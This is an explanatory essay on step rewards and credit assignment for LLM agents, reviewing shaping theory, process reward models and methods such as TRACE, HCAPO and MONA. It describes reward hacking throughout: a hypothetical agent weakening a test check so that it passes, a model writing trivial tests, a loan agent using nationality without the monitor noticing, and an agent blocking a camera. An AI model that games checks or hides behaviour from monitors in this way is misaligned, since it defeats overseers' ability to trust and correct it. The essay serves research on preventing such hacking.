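To find out whether the critic or the final check is encouraging a shortcut, developers can train the same starting model with λ = 0.95 and with λ = 1 for the policy, using several random seeds for each, and count how often each agent weakens a check. If this behavior grows consistently only at 0.95, the critic's bias is the likely cause, and better critic training or a higher λ may remove it. If it grows at both settings, the final check itself probably rewards the shortcut, and changing λ won't fix it.

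## Adding rewards for intermediate steps

A critic can only redistribute a score that the agent sometimes earns, so when success is rare, developers often add rewards for intermediate steps. The agent can then learn before it first completes a task. In *TRCA*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) sampled attempts at several multi-step tasks from a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters. The model failed in 96.5% of its attempts, and 85.6% of the groups that GRPO would compare contained no successes. Human annotators and a language model still judged 72.2% of the actions in failed attempts to be useful, though by a low standard that counted commands that ran without an error.

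An intermediate reward lets training immediately reinforce actions whose benefits come later. It also gives the agent a second quantity to maximise, and the agent may find ways to raise it without getting closer to what the developers want.

### Where step rewards come from

The simplest intermediate reward is a hand-written milestone, such as the points OpenAI Five received for kills and gold. Small rewards and penalties of this kind are common even in training that relies mainly on the outcome. For example, *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent 10 points for completing a simulated household task and subtracted 0.1 for an invalid command.

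A *process reward model* is trained to score individual steps. Its training labels can come from people who read each step, or from the success rate of sampled continuations like those in VinePPO. The two kinds of label can disagree about an unintended strategy. A person could mark the maintenance agent's change to a tolerance as wrong, but a label based on continuations would be favorable because the software then passes 45% of the time instead of 30%.

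A *rubric* is a list of criteria for a good step. A language model can judge every step against the list during training, or it can write the criteria once as fixed rules that ordinary code applies.

Developers can also wait until the episode is over and infer from the outcome which steps mattered. This *hindsight credit* doesn't require them to define a good step, but it relies on the final check, so any error in that check also affects the credit each step receives. Developers could instead have an overseer approve steps without regard to their results, but that option is part of the separate question of whether to train on distant outcomes at all.

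### The bicycle and the shaping theorem

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near its starting point, because it was rewarded for the part of each lap that led towards the goal and was not penalised for the rest.

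Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. The developers give every state *s* a number Φ(*s*), its *potential*, which can be any estimate of how promising the state is. The extra reward for moving from *s* to *s′* is

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Suppose the cyclist's potential is 0 at the start and rises by 0.1 for every 10 metres closer to the goal. With γ = 1, riding 10 metres towards the goal earns +0.1 and riding back earns −0.1, so a lap earns nothing. Under the original scheme, each lap earned +0.1, so a hundred laps earned 10.

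The cancellation works for any path. Over *n* steps, every intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves a discounted total of

$$\gamma^n\,\Phi(s_n) - \Phi(s_0)$$

The first term approaches zero in an endless task with γ below 1, and developers make it zero in a task that ends by setting the potential of every final state to zero. The total is then −Φ(*s*<sub>0</sub>), which depends only on where the agent started.

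Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding a reward of this form doesn't change which policies are best. They also proved that for any other form of extra reward, there is some environment and original reward for which the best policies under the combined reward are not the best under the original one. So without knowing more about the environment, developers can't be sure that any other form is safe.

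### A progress reward for the maintenance agent

Suppose the developers give the maintenance agent a reward of 0.05 whenever one of the software's existing checks changes from failing to passing. If the agent writes proper tests at turn 10, it uses up turns in which it would have made three more checks pass. If it weakens a failing check at turn 60, that check passes immediately. The agent could also get the reward by breaking a check and then repairing it, which leaves the software as it was.

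The table shows what each behaviour contributes to the total reward at γ = 1, under four versions of the scheme.

| Reward | Writes proper tests | Weakens a check | Breaks and repairs a check 20 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final score only | +0.10 | +0.15 | 0 |
| Also +0.05 when a check starts passing | −0.05 | +0.20 | +1.00 |
| Also −0.05 when a check stops passing | −0.05 | +0.20 | 0 |
| Also a deduction at the end of 0.05 per passing check | +0.10 | +0.15 | 0 |

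In the second row, the reward for visible progress makes the agent do worse by taking the patient step and makes the unintended step more attractive. Breaking and repairing checks, the software equivalent of the cyclist's laps, earns as much reward as completing the task. Subtracting reward when a check stops passing removes the gain from this loop, but the agent still does worse by writing tests, because it finishes with fewer visible checks passing.

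Only the last row meets the theorem's conditions. Its potential is 0.05 times the number of passing checks, and the final deduction brings the potential back to zero. This restores the original ranking, so weakening a check still comes first among the three, as it would under RUDDER's reward redistribution.

The last scheme also has no effect on GRPO. All attempts at a task start with the same checks passing, so the extra rewards add up to the same total for every attempt, and this total cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's average. Shaping helps only when the algorithm gives separate credit to separate steps. If the potential equaled the true chance of success, the shaping rewards would match an exact critic's temporal-difference errors.

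With λ at 0.95 per turn, the deduction at turn 200 has almost no weight at turn 60, so it doesn't offset the extra 0.05 for the weakened check until a critic has learned to predict the deduction.

### How learned step rewards lose the guarantee

Most learned step rewards don't have the form the theorem requires. A typical process reward model scores the quality of each step, say between 0 and 1, and the algorithm adds up the scores. An agent can then raise its total by taking more steps. Scoring the change from one state to the next removes this incentive, because a step that doesn't improve the state gets no reward.

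A reward based on changes in potential can still fail at the end of the episode. If the changes add up to the potential of the final state and that amount is not subtracted, the agent earns more for finishing in a state that merely looks good, as in the third row of the table.

The guarantee also requires the algorithm to receive the rewards unchanged. Developers often clip step rewards, average them over a few turns, set negative ones to zero, or divide them by their spread within a group. After any of these operations, gains and losses may no longer cancel.

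Finally, the theorem concerns the best policies under each reward, whereas real training stops early and uses limited data. Two rewards with the same best policy can lead an agent to learn different habits first. For example, if the potential rises when a check passes but not when the agent writes tests, then in a short run the agent may learn to pursue passing checks long before it learns the value of writing tests.

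### What step feedback can catch

The main argument for judging steps is that an agent can reach a right result through faulty work. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared feedback on steps with feedback on final answers for school-level mathematics in *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*. Feedback on final answers alone produced about as many right answers as feedback on steps, and needed fewer labels. To get correct reasoning as well, the team had to use step feedback or a reward model that imitated it.

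Their best system gave a wrong final answer 12.7% of the time, compared with 16.8% for the best earlier result. The share of right answers reached through faulty reasoning fell much further, from 14.0% to 3.4%. A developer who checked only the final answers would have missed this larger improvement.

The maintenance agent's weakened check resembles faulty reasoning that reaches a right answer, so a reviewer who read turn 60 might catch a problem that the final check can't. But the mathematics result is from 2022, and its problems took only a few steps, which people could verify line by line. It is harder to judge whether writing tests at turn 10 was worth the effort, because a reviewer who sees only that turn must guess what will happen in the next 190 and could easily prefer an immediate repair.

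### Exploiting a process reward model

When a process reward model supplies the training reward, the policy can learn to exploit the model's mistakes. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) attributed much of this to the usual practice of adding step scores together. In their mathematics experiments, training on the sum collapsed almost from the beginning. In one failure, the model wrote out thinking steps, which scored well, without solving the problem.

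The PURE method defines the return from a step as the lowest score among the steps still to come, instead of their sum. Suppose a solution has four steps with scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.9. The sum is 2.8, and adding five steps that restate earlier work, each scoring 0.9, would raise it to 7.3. The minimum is 0.2 with or without the extra steps, so the agent can raise it only by improving its worst step.

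Models trained on the minimum step score reached about the same accuracy as models trained on verified answers, in about 30% as many training steps. The best model combined the step scores with verified answers for a tenth of the data and averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks. The need for some verified answers suggests that taking the minimum reduces exploitation of the scores but doesn't end it. A model can also get a high minimum by leaving out any step that might score badly, and the paper describes models that shrank their responses to almost nothing.

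The minimum works better for short solutions than for long episodes. If a process reward model wrongly gives a low score to 1% of good steps, a ten-step solution has about a 10% chance of containing such an error. Over the 190 turns after the maintenance agent writes its tests, the chance is 85%, so the lowest score would usually reflect a mistake by the reward model. Proper tests also expose hidden faults by causing later checks to fail. If the reward model gives a low score to any turn that ends with a failing check, the minimum also assigns that low score to the turn in which the agent wrote the tests.

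### Rewarding progress towards a known answer

Several methods from 2026 assign credit to individual turns without training a process reward model. *TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that search a collection of documents. Each training question has a known right answer, and *TRACE* uses a frozen copy of the starting model to measure how predictable that answer has become after each tool call.

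The frozen model computes the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, given everything in the episode so far. The gap *d*<sub>k</sub> is the negative of this average plus a small constant, and the credit for the next tool call is

$$\delta_k = \log \frac{d_k}{d_{k+1}}$$

A call that halves the gap earns log 2, or 0.69, however large the gap was. In one episode, the agent had to name the venue of a boxing match. Its first search earned +0.88, and opening the match report, which named the venue, earned +5.86. The agent then searched the report again to confirm the name and earned 0.00.

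These credits add up to the difference between the first state and the last, so the agent can't gain credit by repeating itself. But a confirming step also gets no credit, even when it is good practice, and it can lose credit. In another episode, the agent looked for a surname on an incomplete page, found no match, and went on to give a wrong answer. The look-up received a credit of −4.05, although the mistake was treating an incomplete page as proof.

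One-step credit also undervalues a search whose benefit appears only when the agent opens a page. The method therefore gives each call a weighted average of its own credit and that of the next two calls, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. In a third episode, two unhelpful pages received credits of −1.03 and −1.04 before a third page received +6.05. Averaging raises the first two credits to +0.82 and +2.11. This avoids penalizing an agent that has to look in several places, but it also rewards opening unhelpful pages. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that the credits no longer cancel exactly after averaging, or after they add an extra share of the outcome to the last few calls.

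They trained two Qwen3 models with up to 60 tool calls per episode and added the turn credit to the usual GRPO advantage. Accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark with a fixed set of documents, rose from 30.0% with GRPO alone to 35.6% for the smaller model, and from 36.4% to 42.6% for the larger one. Too much weight on the turn credit reduced the smaller model's accuracy to 31.1%, and the longest look-ahead they tried reduced it to 28.9%, below plain GRPO. Most of these comparisons come from single training runs.

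A window of three calls would not help the maintenance agent, whose tests may take dozens of turns to prove useful. The method also needs a short known answer, and Tao and colleagues doubt that it would work for a code change spread over several files. Because the frozen model reads the agent's queries as well as the search results, an agent might exploit the method by listing plausible names in its queries to raise the answer's probability.

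### Rewarding criteria the first time

TRCA, the method of Zhang and colleagues, uses a rubric of 15 yes-or-no rules, which a language model writes for each benchmark before training. Five detect useful information, five detect completed operations and five detect invalid or pointless actions. Ordinary code then applies the rules to every step, so no model judges the agent during training.

The method uses the rules to calculate two rewards. The agent receives the first whenever a step meets a rule, even one it has met before, and invalid actions reduce this reward. The agent receives the second, calculated as the change in a running total, only the first time it meets a positive rule. The default weights are 0.2 for the first reward and 0.8 for the second.

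The agent might earn the first reward by repeating actions in a loop, but not the second. Removing the repeatable reward lowered the small Qwen model's success rate on household tasks from 92.0% to 88.3%, so that reward provides useful information. Neither reward meets the conditions of the shaping theorem, because the agent keeps the accumulated reward when the episode ends.

For the maintenance agent, a rule such as "a failing check now passes" would reward the agent for weakening the check at turn 60. Adding a rule such as "the agent wrote tests before editing" would reward early tests, including ones that check nothing. The developers would have to think of each shortcut before writing the rules.

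### Judging steps after a success

HCAPO, the method of Tan and colleagues, assigns credit in hindsight. After an episode succeeds, the algorithm gives the model the outcome and measures the probability the model now assigns to each of its earlier actions. Actions more probable than the episode's average get more credit, and less probable ones get less. The algorithm adds this credit to the GRPO advantage.

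The idea rests on the fact that the probability of an action given success, divided by its ordinary probability, equals the chance of success after the action divided by the overall chance of success. If the maintenance agent rarely takes either step, the exact ratio is 0.40/0.30, or 1.33, for the tests and 0.45/0.30, or 1.5, for the weakened check. For the summary habit it is 1. The exact ratio therefore puts the three in the same order as the final check does. The method also limits the ratio to between 0.8 and 1.2, so the tests and the weakened check would both get 1.2.

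On household tasks, the model readily identified a final action such as cleaning an object as useful, but it sometimes gave low scores to necessary earlier steps, such as walking to the right place or opening a container. Tan and colleagues therefore averaged each step's value with that of the next one, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's success rate from 91.4% to 96.9%. The smaller model gained only 0.2 points. One round of this averaging moves credit back by a single step, which is enough for opening a cupboard but not for tests whose benefits appear much later.

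The method also discounts by a factor of 0.95 per step and, in its theoretical analysis, compares each step with an average over all steps. Together, these put early actions at the same disadvantage as discounting by turn with a shared average. A delay of eight steps reduces an action's value by about a third, as much as the difference between the highest and lowest hindsight ratios.

### Choosing between whole-episode and step credit

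*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents GACA, which mixes two existing estimates without adding a new reward. One is the GRPO advantage of the whole episode. The other comes from an earlier method, GiGPO, which finds steps with the same observation across several attempts, then compares how well each attempt went from there.

The mixture depends on how surprising the agent's message was. The algorithm measures surprise by dividing the average negative log-probability of the message's tokens by the average for the episode. The step comparison provides 75% of the credit for a message of average surprise, and all of the credit for one at least twice as surprising.

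The ablations are stronger evidence for the idea than the headline scores, because they hold the rest of the training fixed. With the small Qwen model on household tasks, the adaptive mixture reached 96.9%, compared with 93.1% for the best fixed mixture. Shuffling the surprise scores among the steps of each episode lowered the result to 88.5%, so it mattered which steps got which mixture.

Surprise is only an indirect sign of importance. In another test, two samples of the agent's choice led to different actions 17.9% of the time at surprising steps, compared with 10.4% at other steps. This shows that the agent was undecided at those steps, but not that its decisions affected the result. Once weakening a check became routine for the maintenance agent, the message would no longer be surprising, and its credit would depend more on the whole episode. The step comparison would rarely help either,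 because two attempts at a 200-turn software task almost never produce the same observation after they diverge.

### Comparing the reported gains

TRCA, HCAPO and GACA all report results on ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text, and WebShop, which simulates online shopping. The HCAPO and GACA experiments allow up to 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop. The figures are percentages of successful tasks, and all results on these two benchmarks use a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters.

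| Method | Benchmark | GRPO, as given in the same paper | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | BrowseComp-Plus, Qwen3-30B | 36.4 | 42.6 |
| HCAPO | ALFWorld | 77.6 | 91.4 |
| HCAPO | WebShop | 66.1 | 73.8 |
| TRCA | ALFWorld | 83.3 | 94.5 |
| TRCA | WebShop | 75.0 | 83.8 |
| GACA | ALFWorld | 77.6 | 98.2 |
| GACA | WebShop | 66.1 | 83.6 |

All four methods beat GRPO in their own papers, but the size of the gain depends heavily on which GRPO result is used as the baseline. On WebShop, GRPO scores 66.1% in the HCAPO paper, which takes that figure from earlier work, and 75.0% in the TRCA paper. The second figure is higher than HCAPO's own 73.8%, so the apparent benefit of hindsight credit on that benchmark could come from a weaker baseline. On a set of seven question-answering tests, the HCAPO paper reports an average of 48.3% for the 7-billion-parameter model, but the seven scores it lists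 average 47.3%, only 0.1 points above GiGPO.

GACA's results call for similar caution. The paper takes its competitors' scores from other work and trains only one model of each size. The small ALFWorld model trained for 300 updates, twice as many as HCAPO's, and the reported 96.9% comes from the checkpoint that did best in validation. After 150 updates, the model had reached 92.2%.

TRCA provides stronger evidence that step credit speeds up learning when successes are scarce. On the two-object ALFWorld tasks, the small model reached 69.2% with TRCA after 3,840 sampled episodes, compared with 46.7% with GRPO after 6,400. One would expect this from a method that can learn from failed episodes. HCAPO's hindsight credit, by contrast, is a multiple of the final reward, so it is zero in every failed episode.

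### Success rates and unintended strategies

None of the main experiments with these four methods counts how often the agent does something its developers would reject. TRACE's experiments measure accuracy, the length of the interaction and the credits in ten sample episodes. TRCA's measure success, task scores and speed of learning, and GACA's add the amount of computing used and the variety of the agent's actions.

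The HCAPO paper comes closest to examining the agent's conduct. On WebShop, episodes averaged about 5.8 steps, compared with 7.8 under GRPO, and the share of "redundant" actions fell. But the paper counted an action as redundant if the model itself gave it a low hindsight score, the same score that training rewarded. A useful precaution, such as comparing a second product before buying, could also score low. The experiment doesn't show whether the agent dropped wasted steps, precautions or both.

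The benchmarks also give agents little opportunity to take the kind of shortcut that worries the maintenance agent's developers. In ALFWorld, a household simulator tracks whether the plate is clean, and the agent can't edit the simulator. Good results there are therefore weak evidence that a step reward would be safe in a task where the agent can alter the measure of progress, as a software agent can by editing the files that its checks read.

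HCAPO and GACA mostly redistribute credit for an outcome, so their main risk is that when the final check rewards a shortcut, they reinforce it more precisely. TRACE and TRCA also add a new measure of progress, so they can make a behaviour more common even if it never improves the outcome.

### Testing a step reward before and during training

Developers can test a step reward before training by writing or recording a few episodes of the maintenance task and calculating the total reward for each. The set should include an episode with proper tests, one that goes straight to the repairs, one that weakens a check, one that breaks and repairs the same check several times, and one that pads honest work with pointless steps. If repeated breaking and repairing or padding increases the total, the agent will probably discover it. If the episode that skips the tests outscores the one that includes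 them by more than the tests add to the final score, the step reward discourages patience.

Both the measure of progress and the final check should use something the agent can't change, such as an untouched copy of the original checks. If the developers fixed only the measure of progress, weakening a check would no longer earn the 0.05 for visible progress, but it would still earn the 0.15 from the final check.

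During training, developers should plot the step reward and the final score separately. If the step reward rises while the final score stays flat, the agent may be adding unnecessary steps or repeating them in a loop. If the agent weakens a check, both will rise, so the plots won't reveal the problem.

As with γ and λ, the developers can compare training runs with and without the step reward by counting early tests and weakened checks. They need to intervene on the episodes themselves to find out which turns the step reward acted through. They can also switch off the step reward and continue the run on the final score. This should gradually remove unwanted behaviour that lowers the score, but a habit that doesn't affect the score may remain.

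## Deciding whether to train on distant outcomes at all

Passing the final score back to early turns can teach an agent that testing early raises the score, but it can also teach the agent that weakening a check does. Better credit assignment strengthens both lessons. Instead of passing the score back, developers can have an overseer, either a person or a model standing in for one, estimate how useful each action will be and immediately reward the agent with that estimate. The agent can still learn to prepare for the distant future, but training reinforces only the preparations that the overseer expects to help.

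### Short-sighted optimisation with far-sighted approval

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, developed this idea into a training method at Google DeepMind. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state *s*<sub>i</sub>, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action *a* that maximises

$$r(s_i, a) + \mathbb{E}\,[v(s_{i+1})]$$

where *v* is the expected sum of all later rewards. This second term is what carries a distant outcome back to an early action. MONA removes it and maximises

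$$r^I(s_i, a) + r^A(s_i, a)$$

Here *r*<sup>I</sup> is the immediate reward and *r*<sup>A</sup> is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The algorithm cuts each recorded episode into one-step episodes, adds the approval to each step's reward, and runs an ordinary policy-gradient update.

In the maintenance task, an overseer who expects the tests at turn 10 to raise the chance of passing by ten percentage points would immediately give them a reward of 0.10. The final score would still arrive at turn 200, but it would count only towards that turn's action.

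A critic at λ = 0 also credits each action using a prediction, but it learns that prediction from final scores, which are higher when the check is weakened. An overseer relies on an understanding of the task, which can be a better or worse guide than the critic's prediction. The overseers' scores in this table are illustrative.

| Source of the credit | Writes proper tests | Weakens a check |
|---|---|---|
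| Final score, passed back | +0.10 | +0.15 |
| Overseer who understands both actions | +0.10 | −0.20 |
| Overseer who overlooks the widened tolerance | +0.10 | 0 |
| Overseer who mistakes the weakened check for a repair | +0.10 | +0.05 |
| Overseer who thinks early tests waste time | −0.05 | −0.20 |

Even if the overseer misses the widened tolerance, MONA gives the agent no reason to weaken checks. This is its main attraction, since ordinary training would reinforce the shortcut until somebody noticed it. But an overseer who undervalues tests will train the agent not to write them, however much they help.

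Farquhar and colleagues also prove that short-sighted optimisation can produce a good agent. If the approval equals the expected future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds an optimal policy. If it equals the expected future reward under an expert's policy, the trained agent does at least as well as the expert, because in every state it picks the action that would be best if the expert took over afterwards. Both proofs assume perfect optimisation and measure success by the original reward, so they show what good foresight could achieve but not how to obtain that foresight.

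### Single steps, multiple steps and the incentive theorem

The MONA paper divides reward hacking into two kinds. In *single-step reward hacking*, one undesired action earns a high reward. In *multi-step reward hacking*, an undesired strategy earns a high return through at least two steps, each necessary but not enough on its own. For example, the maintenance agent might widen a tolerance at turn 60 and then, at turn 90, make a faulty repair that passes only because the tolerance is wider. Overseers may find such strategies harder to catch, because an early step can undermine the evaluation of a later one.

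The paper's main theorem concerns which variables an agent could gain by influencing. In a diagram with an arrow from each variable to every variable it affects, an agent has a *control incentive* on a variable if a path of arrows runs from its action, through that variable, to a reward that training maximises for that action. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, such a path runs from the widened tolerance at turn 60, through every later state of the software, to the score at turn 200. The agent therefore has a control incentive on all later states and rewards.

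Under MONA, training adjusts the action at turn 60 using only the reward and approval for that turn. The action can still affect the final score, but that score no longer counts when training adjusts the action. By the theorem, the agent has a control incentive on the current state, reward and approval, and on nothing later.

The agent can therefore still gain by persuading the overseer that a bad action will help, for example by describing the widened tolerance as a bug fix. Weakening a check at turn 200 would also increase its reward, since the final score counts for that turn. The theorem is about incentives, so it doesn't guarantee behaviour. A model may weaken checks out of a habit from earlier training, and MONA would discourage this only if the overseer scored the weakening lower than the alternatives.

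### Writing tests, then code

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments. Both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether earlier steps also got credit for later rewards.

In the first environment, Gemini 1.5 Flash solved short Python problems in two steps. It first wrote ten tests, and a fixed language model scored them for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. It then wrote code, and the reward for the code depended mainly on how many of those tests it passed. The reward for the tests had a tenth of that reward's weight.

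The agent given ordinary training earned more reward than the MONA agent, but its code did worse on separate, high-quality tests that it never saw. After about 500 training steps, it had learned to write trivial tests and code that passed them. When asked to sort a list, it wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and submitted code that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Both agents tried multi-step hacks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. The results held across ten random seeds for each method.

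This experiment is the closest of the three to the maintenance task. Passing the reward for the code back to the tests taught the agent to write useless tests, because they made the next reward easier to earn. In principle, this method should have shown the agent why good tests matter.

Two details of the set-up probably made the effect stronger. The reward penalised long code, which favoured trivial solutions. The researchers also told the model to act as a "bad programmer" so that training had room to improve it, and they believe this affected what the model explored. The experiment shows that ordinary training can corrupt an early step, but not how often this would happen with a normal prompt.

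### Deciding on loans

The second environment tested whether an agent would use information it was supposed to ignore. The same model read an invented loan application and had to summarise it without the applicant's nationality. It then accepted or rejected the application after reading only its own summary. A monitor, also a language model, penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at nationality.

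The researchers built the data so that an applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it every time. With a reward of +1 for a correct decision and −1 for a wrong one, an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The MONA agent reached roughly this level. The ordinary agent scored higher, which should have been impossible without information about nationality.

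The monitor hardly ever objected to either agent. To find out what the agents' decisions depended on, the researchers changed only the nationality in each application and still counted the same decision as correct. The ordinary agent's performance fell sharply, while the MONA agent's didn't change. A developer who looked only at the reward and the monitor would have preferred the ordinary agent.

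It is less clear that the monitor's penalty caused the concealment. In one run, the team accidentally reversed the penalty and rewarded mentions of nationality, yet the ordinary agent still avoided mentioning it openly. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the model tended not to mention nationality even before training. The experiment does show that a reward for the final decision changed the summaries in a way the monitor missed.

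The researchers also tested whether the agent's two steps were working together by giving its summaries to an untrained copy of the model and asking the copy to decide. Early in ordinary training, the copy did nearly as well as the trained agent, so the hack depended little on coordination between the steps. Later the trained agent did better than the copy because it had become better at using its own summaries. This suggests that a single-step hack can develop into a multi-step strategy as training continues.

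### Blocking the camera

Both language-model tasks had only two steps, so Farquhar and colleagues used a small simulated grid to study longer sequences. The agent earns 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a box going in. The designers want the agent to push in one of the two boxes. If the agent first uses a box to block the camera's view, it can push in both and earn a point for each.

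The researchers could set exactly how many steps ahead the agent optimised, up to the full 50 steps of an episode. To generate the approval, they calculated the expected future reward of a policy that did the task as intended, then added varying amounts of random error to imitate an imperfect overseer. The fully short-sighted agent didn't learn to block the camera, but blocking became more likely as the horizon grew. When the approval was very inaccurate, a short-sighted agent often failed at the task and needed a longer horizon to do well.

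Some intermediate settings gave good performance without hacking. The safe range was wider when the agent needed two or three boxes to block the camera, because the hack took more steps. Developers of a real agent wouldn't know how many steps the shortest hack needs, so they would have to choose the horizon cautiously. A longer horizon also doesn't always make an agent more effective. The paper gives a small example in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and one that looks two steps ahead earns −91, because the option that looks best after two steps leads to a bad result later.

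The team repeated the comparison with neural networks and PPO. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) gives the rates from the data the team released.

| Training | Blocks the camera and scores twice | Behaves as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with accurate approval | 0% | 99.9% |

In another test, the researchers started MONA training from a policy that always blocked the camera, and the training removed the behaviour. MONA can therefore remove a hack an agent has already learned, as well as keep an agent from discovering one. But the approval in these tests came from a policy that already had the right answer, which is the most favourable case.

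Ordinary training doesn't always find a multi-step hack. In an auction environment that Farquhar and colleagues left out of their main results, two agents could have earned more by agreeing on who would win each auction. The agents tried various ways of coordinating but settled into competitive bidding under both training methods. The researchers suspect problems with the training set-up and call the result inconclusive.

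### Approval based on outcomes

An overseer's predictions take a lot of work and are sometimes wrong. An alternative is to check what happens after each action and approve of the actions that turn out well. Farquhar and colleagues tried this in the loan task. After the agent wrote a summary, a frozen model made the loan decision, and the researchers used the resulting reward as the approval for the summary. The agent still optimised only one step at a time.

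The hacking returned. The agent had learned to write summaries that led the frozen model to use nationality, so the decisions changed again when the researchers changed an applicant's nationality. Short-sighted optimisation had removed the agent's incentive to coordinate with its own later steps, but the agent could coordinate with the frozen model instead.

This result matters for methods that infer each step's credit from outcomes, such as sampling continuations from each step or judging actions in hindsight after a success. These methods would also reward the maintenance agent for weakening a check, even if the algorithm never passed a reward from one turn to another, so they can't be relied on to protect against a flawed final check. The evidence is one experiment with two steps, so it doesn't show how quickly an agent would find such a hack in a longer task.

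Step rewards aren't enough to prevent hacking either. The ordinary agents in all three experiments received the same step rewards as the MONA agents but still learned to hack, because later rewards also reinforced their earlier actions.

Farquhar and colleagues describe six ways to construct approval, in roughly decreasing order of safety.

| How the overseer scores an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
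| Predicts whether it would help the overseer to finish the task personally | Rejects good plans that the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts its usefulness if the agent continues | Misses benefits that the overseer can't foresee |
| Asks a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market or research team | The predictor may foresee a high reward without noting that it comes from a hack |
| Finishes the task personally, perhaps in a simulator, and uses the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
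| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the result | Allows any hack that works in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish in the real environment and uses the result | Same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

The paper predicts that the second option will be right in many cases, and its main experiments used that kind of approval. Nobody has yet tested the whole range on a realistic task.

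### What approval costs

Training with MONA means giving up strategies that work for reasons the overseer can't see. The paper's example is a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Top players thought the move was a blunder and recognised its brilliance only after the game. An overseer who scored moves by how promising they looked would have discouraged it. In Go this would be a pure loss, because the rules define winning exactly. But when an agent can influence its own evaluation, a baffling action that earns a high reward could be brilliant or a hack, and the overseer may be unable to tell which.

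How much patience an agent loses by training on approval instead of outcomes depends on whether overseers recognise good preparation. If they expect early tests to be worth 0.02 and an immediate repair to be worth 0.05, the agent will learn to make the repair, even if the tests are actually worth 0.10. Outcome training could eventually correct this mistake, but approval training can't. Approval training is faster when the overseers are right. If scores for the same action had a standard deviation of 0.20, the sample-size formula would require about 63 scored turns with tests and 63 without, compared with 353 whole episodes of each when the only signal is pass or fail.

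People can't score every turn, because a run of 10,000 maintenance episodes contains 2 million of them. Developers would need a model to imitate the overseer, and the agent could exploit that model's errors. Heath first tried to study this in the camera environment, using simple classifiers that predicted whether an action was part of intended or hacking behaviour. The best agent trained with these classifiers never blocked the camera, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

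That is weak evidence that learned approval is safe. Heath trained the agents for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, and ran most settings only once. As Heath points out, an agent that fails at nearly everything has little chance to hack. Longer training could make these agents competent or bring the hacking back.

MONA also doesn't prevent hacks that take a single step. In the programming task, the agent could still hard-code the answers its tests expected while writing its solution. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than an overseer can evaluate accurately. This advice conflicts with the use of macro actions, which made training on long tasks more stable. If the maintenance agent bundles 20 turns into one action and submits a 400-line change, an overseer can much more easily miss a widened tolerance.

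The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a more basic objection in a 2020 essay against myopic training. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Ngo highlighted the risk that a model learns to do its own optimising while it is running. A short training horizon limits which consequences training rewards, but a language model can still plan many turns ahead when it acts. It may have learned to do so from human writing, and an overseer who approves of far-sighted steps will encourage such planning. If the model has undesirable aims, it could pursue a multi-step hack that training never rewarded.

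Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA can't rule this out. They claim only that it removes the incentive that reinforcement learning would otherwise add, so how much MONA protects depends on whether a model's hacks come mainly from the reward or from what it learned elsewhere. The experiment in which MONA eliminated camera-blocking supports their claim, but it used a small network on a grid, which is a poor test of a model that can reason about its situation.

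### Selection outside the training loop

Developers can also undo short-sighted training by how they choose between models. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) demonstrated this with a simple test of patience. At every step, an agent either cooperates or defects. Cooperating lowers its immediate reward by 0.5 and raises its reward at the next step by 1. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5.

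The researchers trained agents with γ = 0, so only the immediate reward counted and the agents should have learned to defect. With ordinary training, they almost always did. The researchers then added *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel, regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts their settings. In large populations, the agents often learned to cooperate, although γ was still 0 and the rewards hadn't changed.

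This happens partly because selection works over a longer period than the training inside it. An agent that cooperated earlier is receiving the benefits when agents are compared, so it is more likely to survive and be copied. The effect also appeared when selection took place after every step. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to correlation, since an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step and is being rewarded for it. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, could make the same mistake without any outer selection. With γ = 0, it kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs.

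The same thing could happen to the maintenance agent through ordinary model selection. Suppose developers train two versions with MONA, and one happens to weaken a check in 20% of its episodes. That version passes the flawed final check 33% of the time, compared with 30% for the other. If the developers test both on 200 tasks and keep the one with the higher score, then about three times out of four they will keep the version that weakens checks. A single choice has a much weaker effect than population-based training, which repeatedly copies the winners. But the effects of repeated tuning and selection add up, and each round uses the distant outcome that MONA was supposed to exclude.

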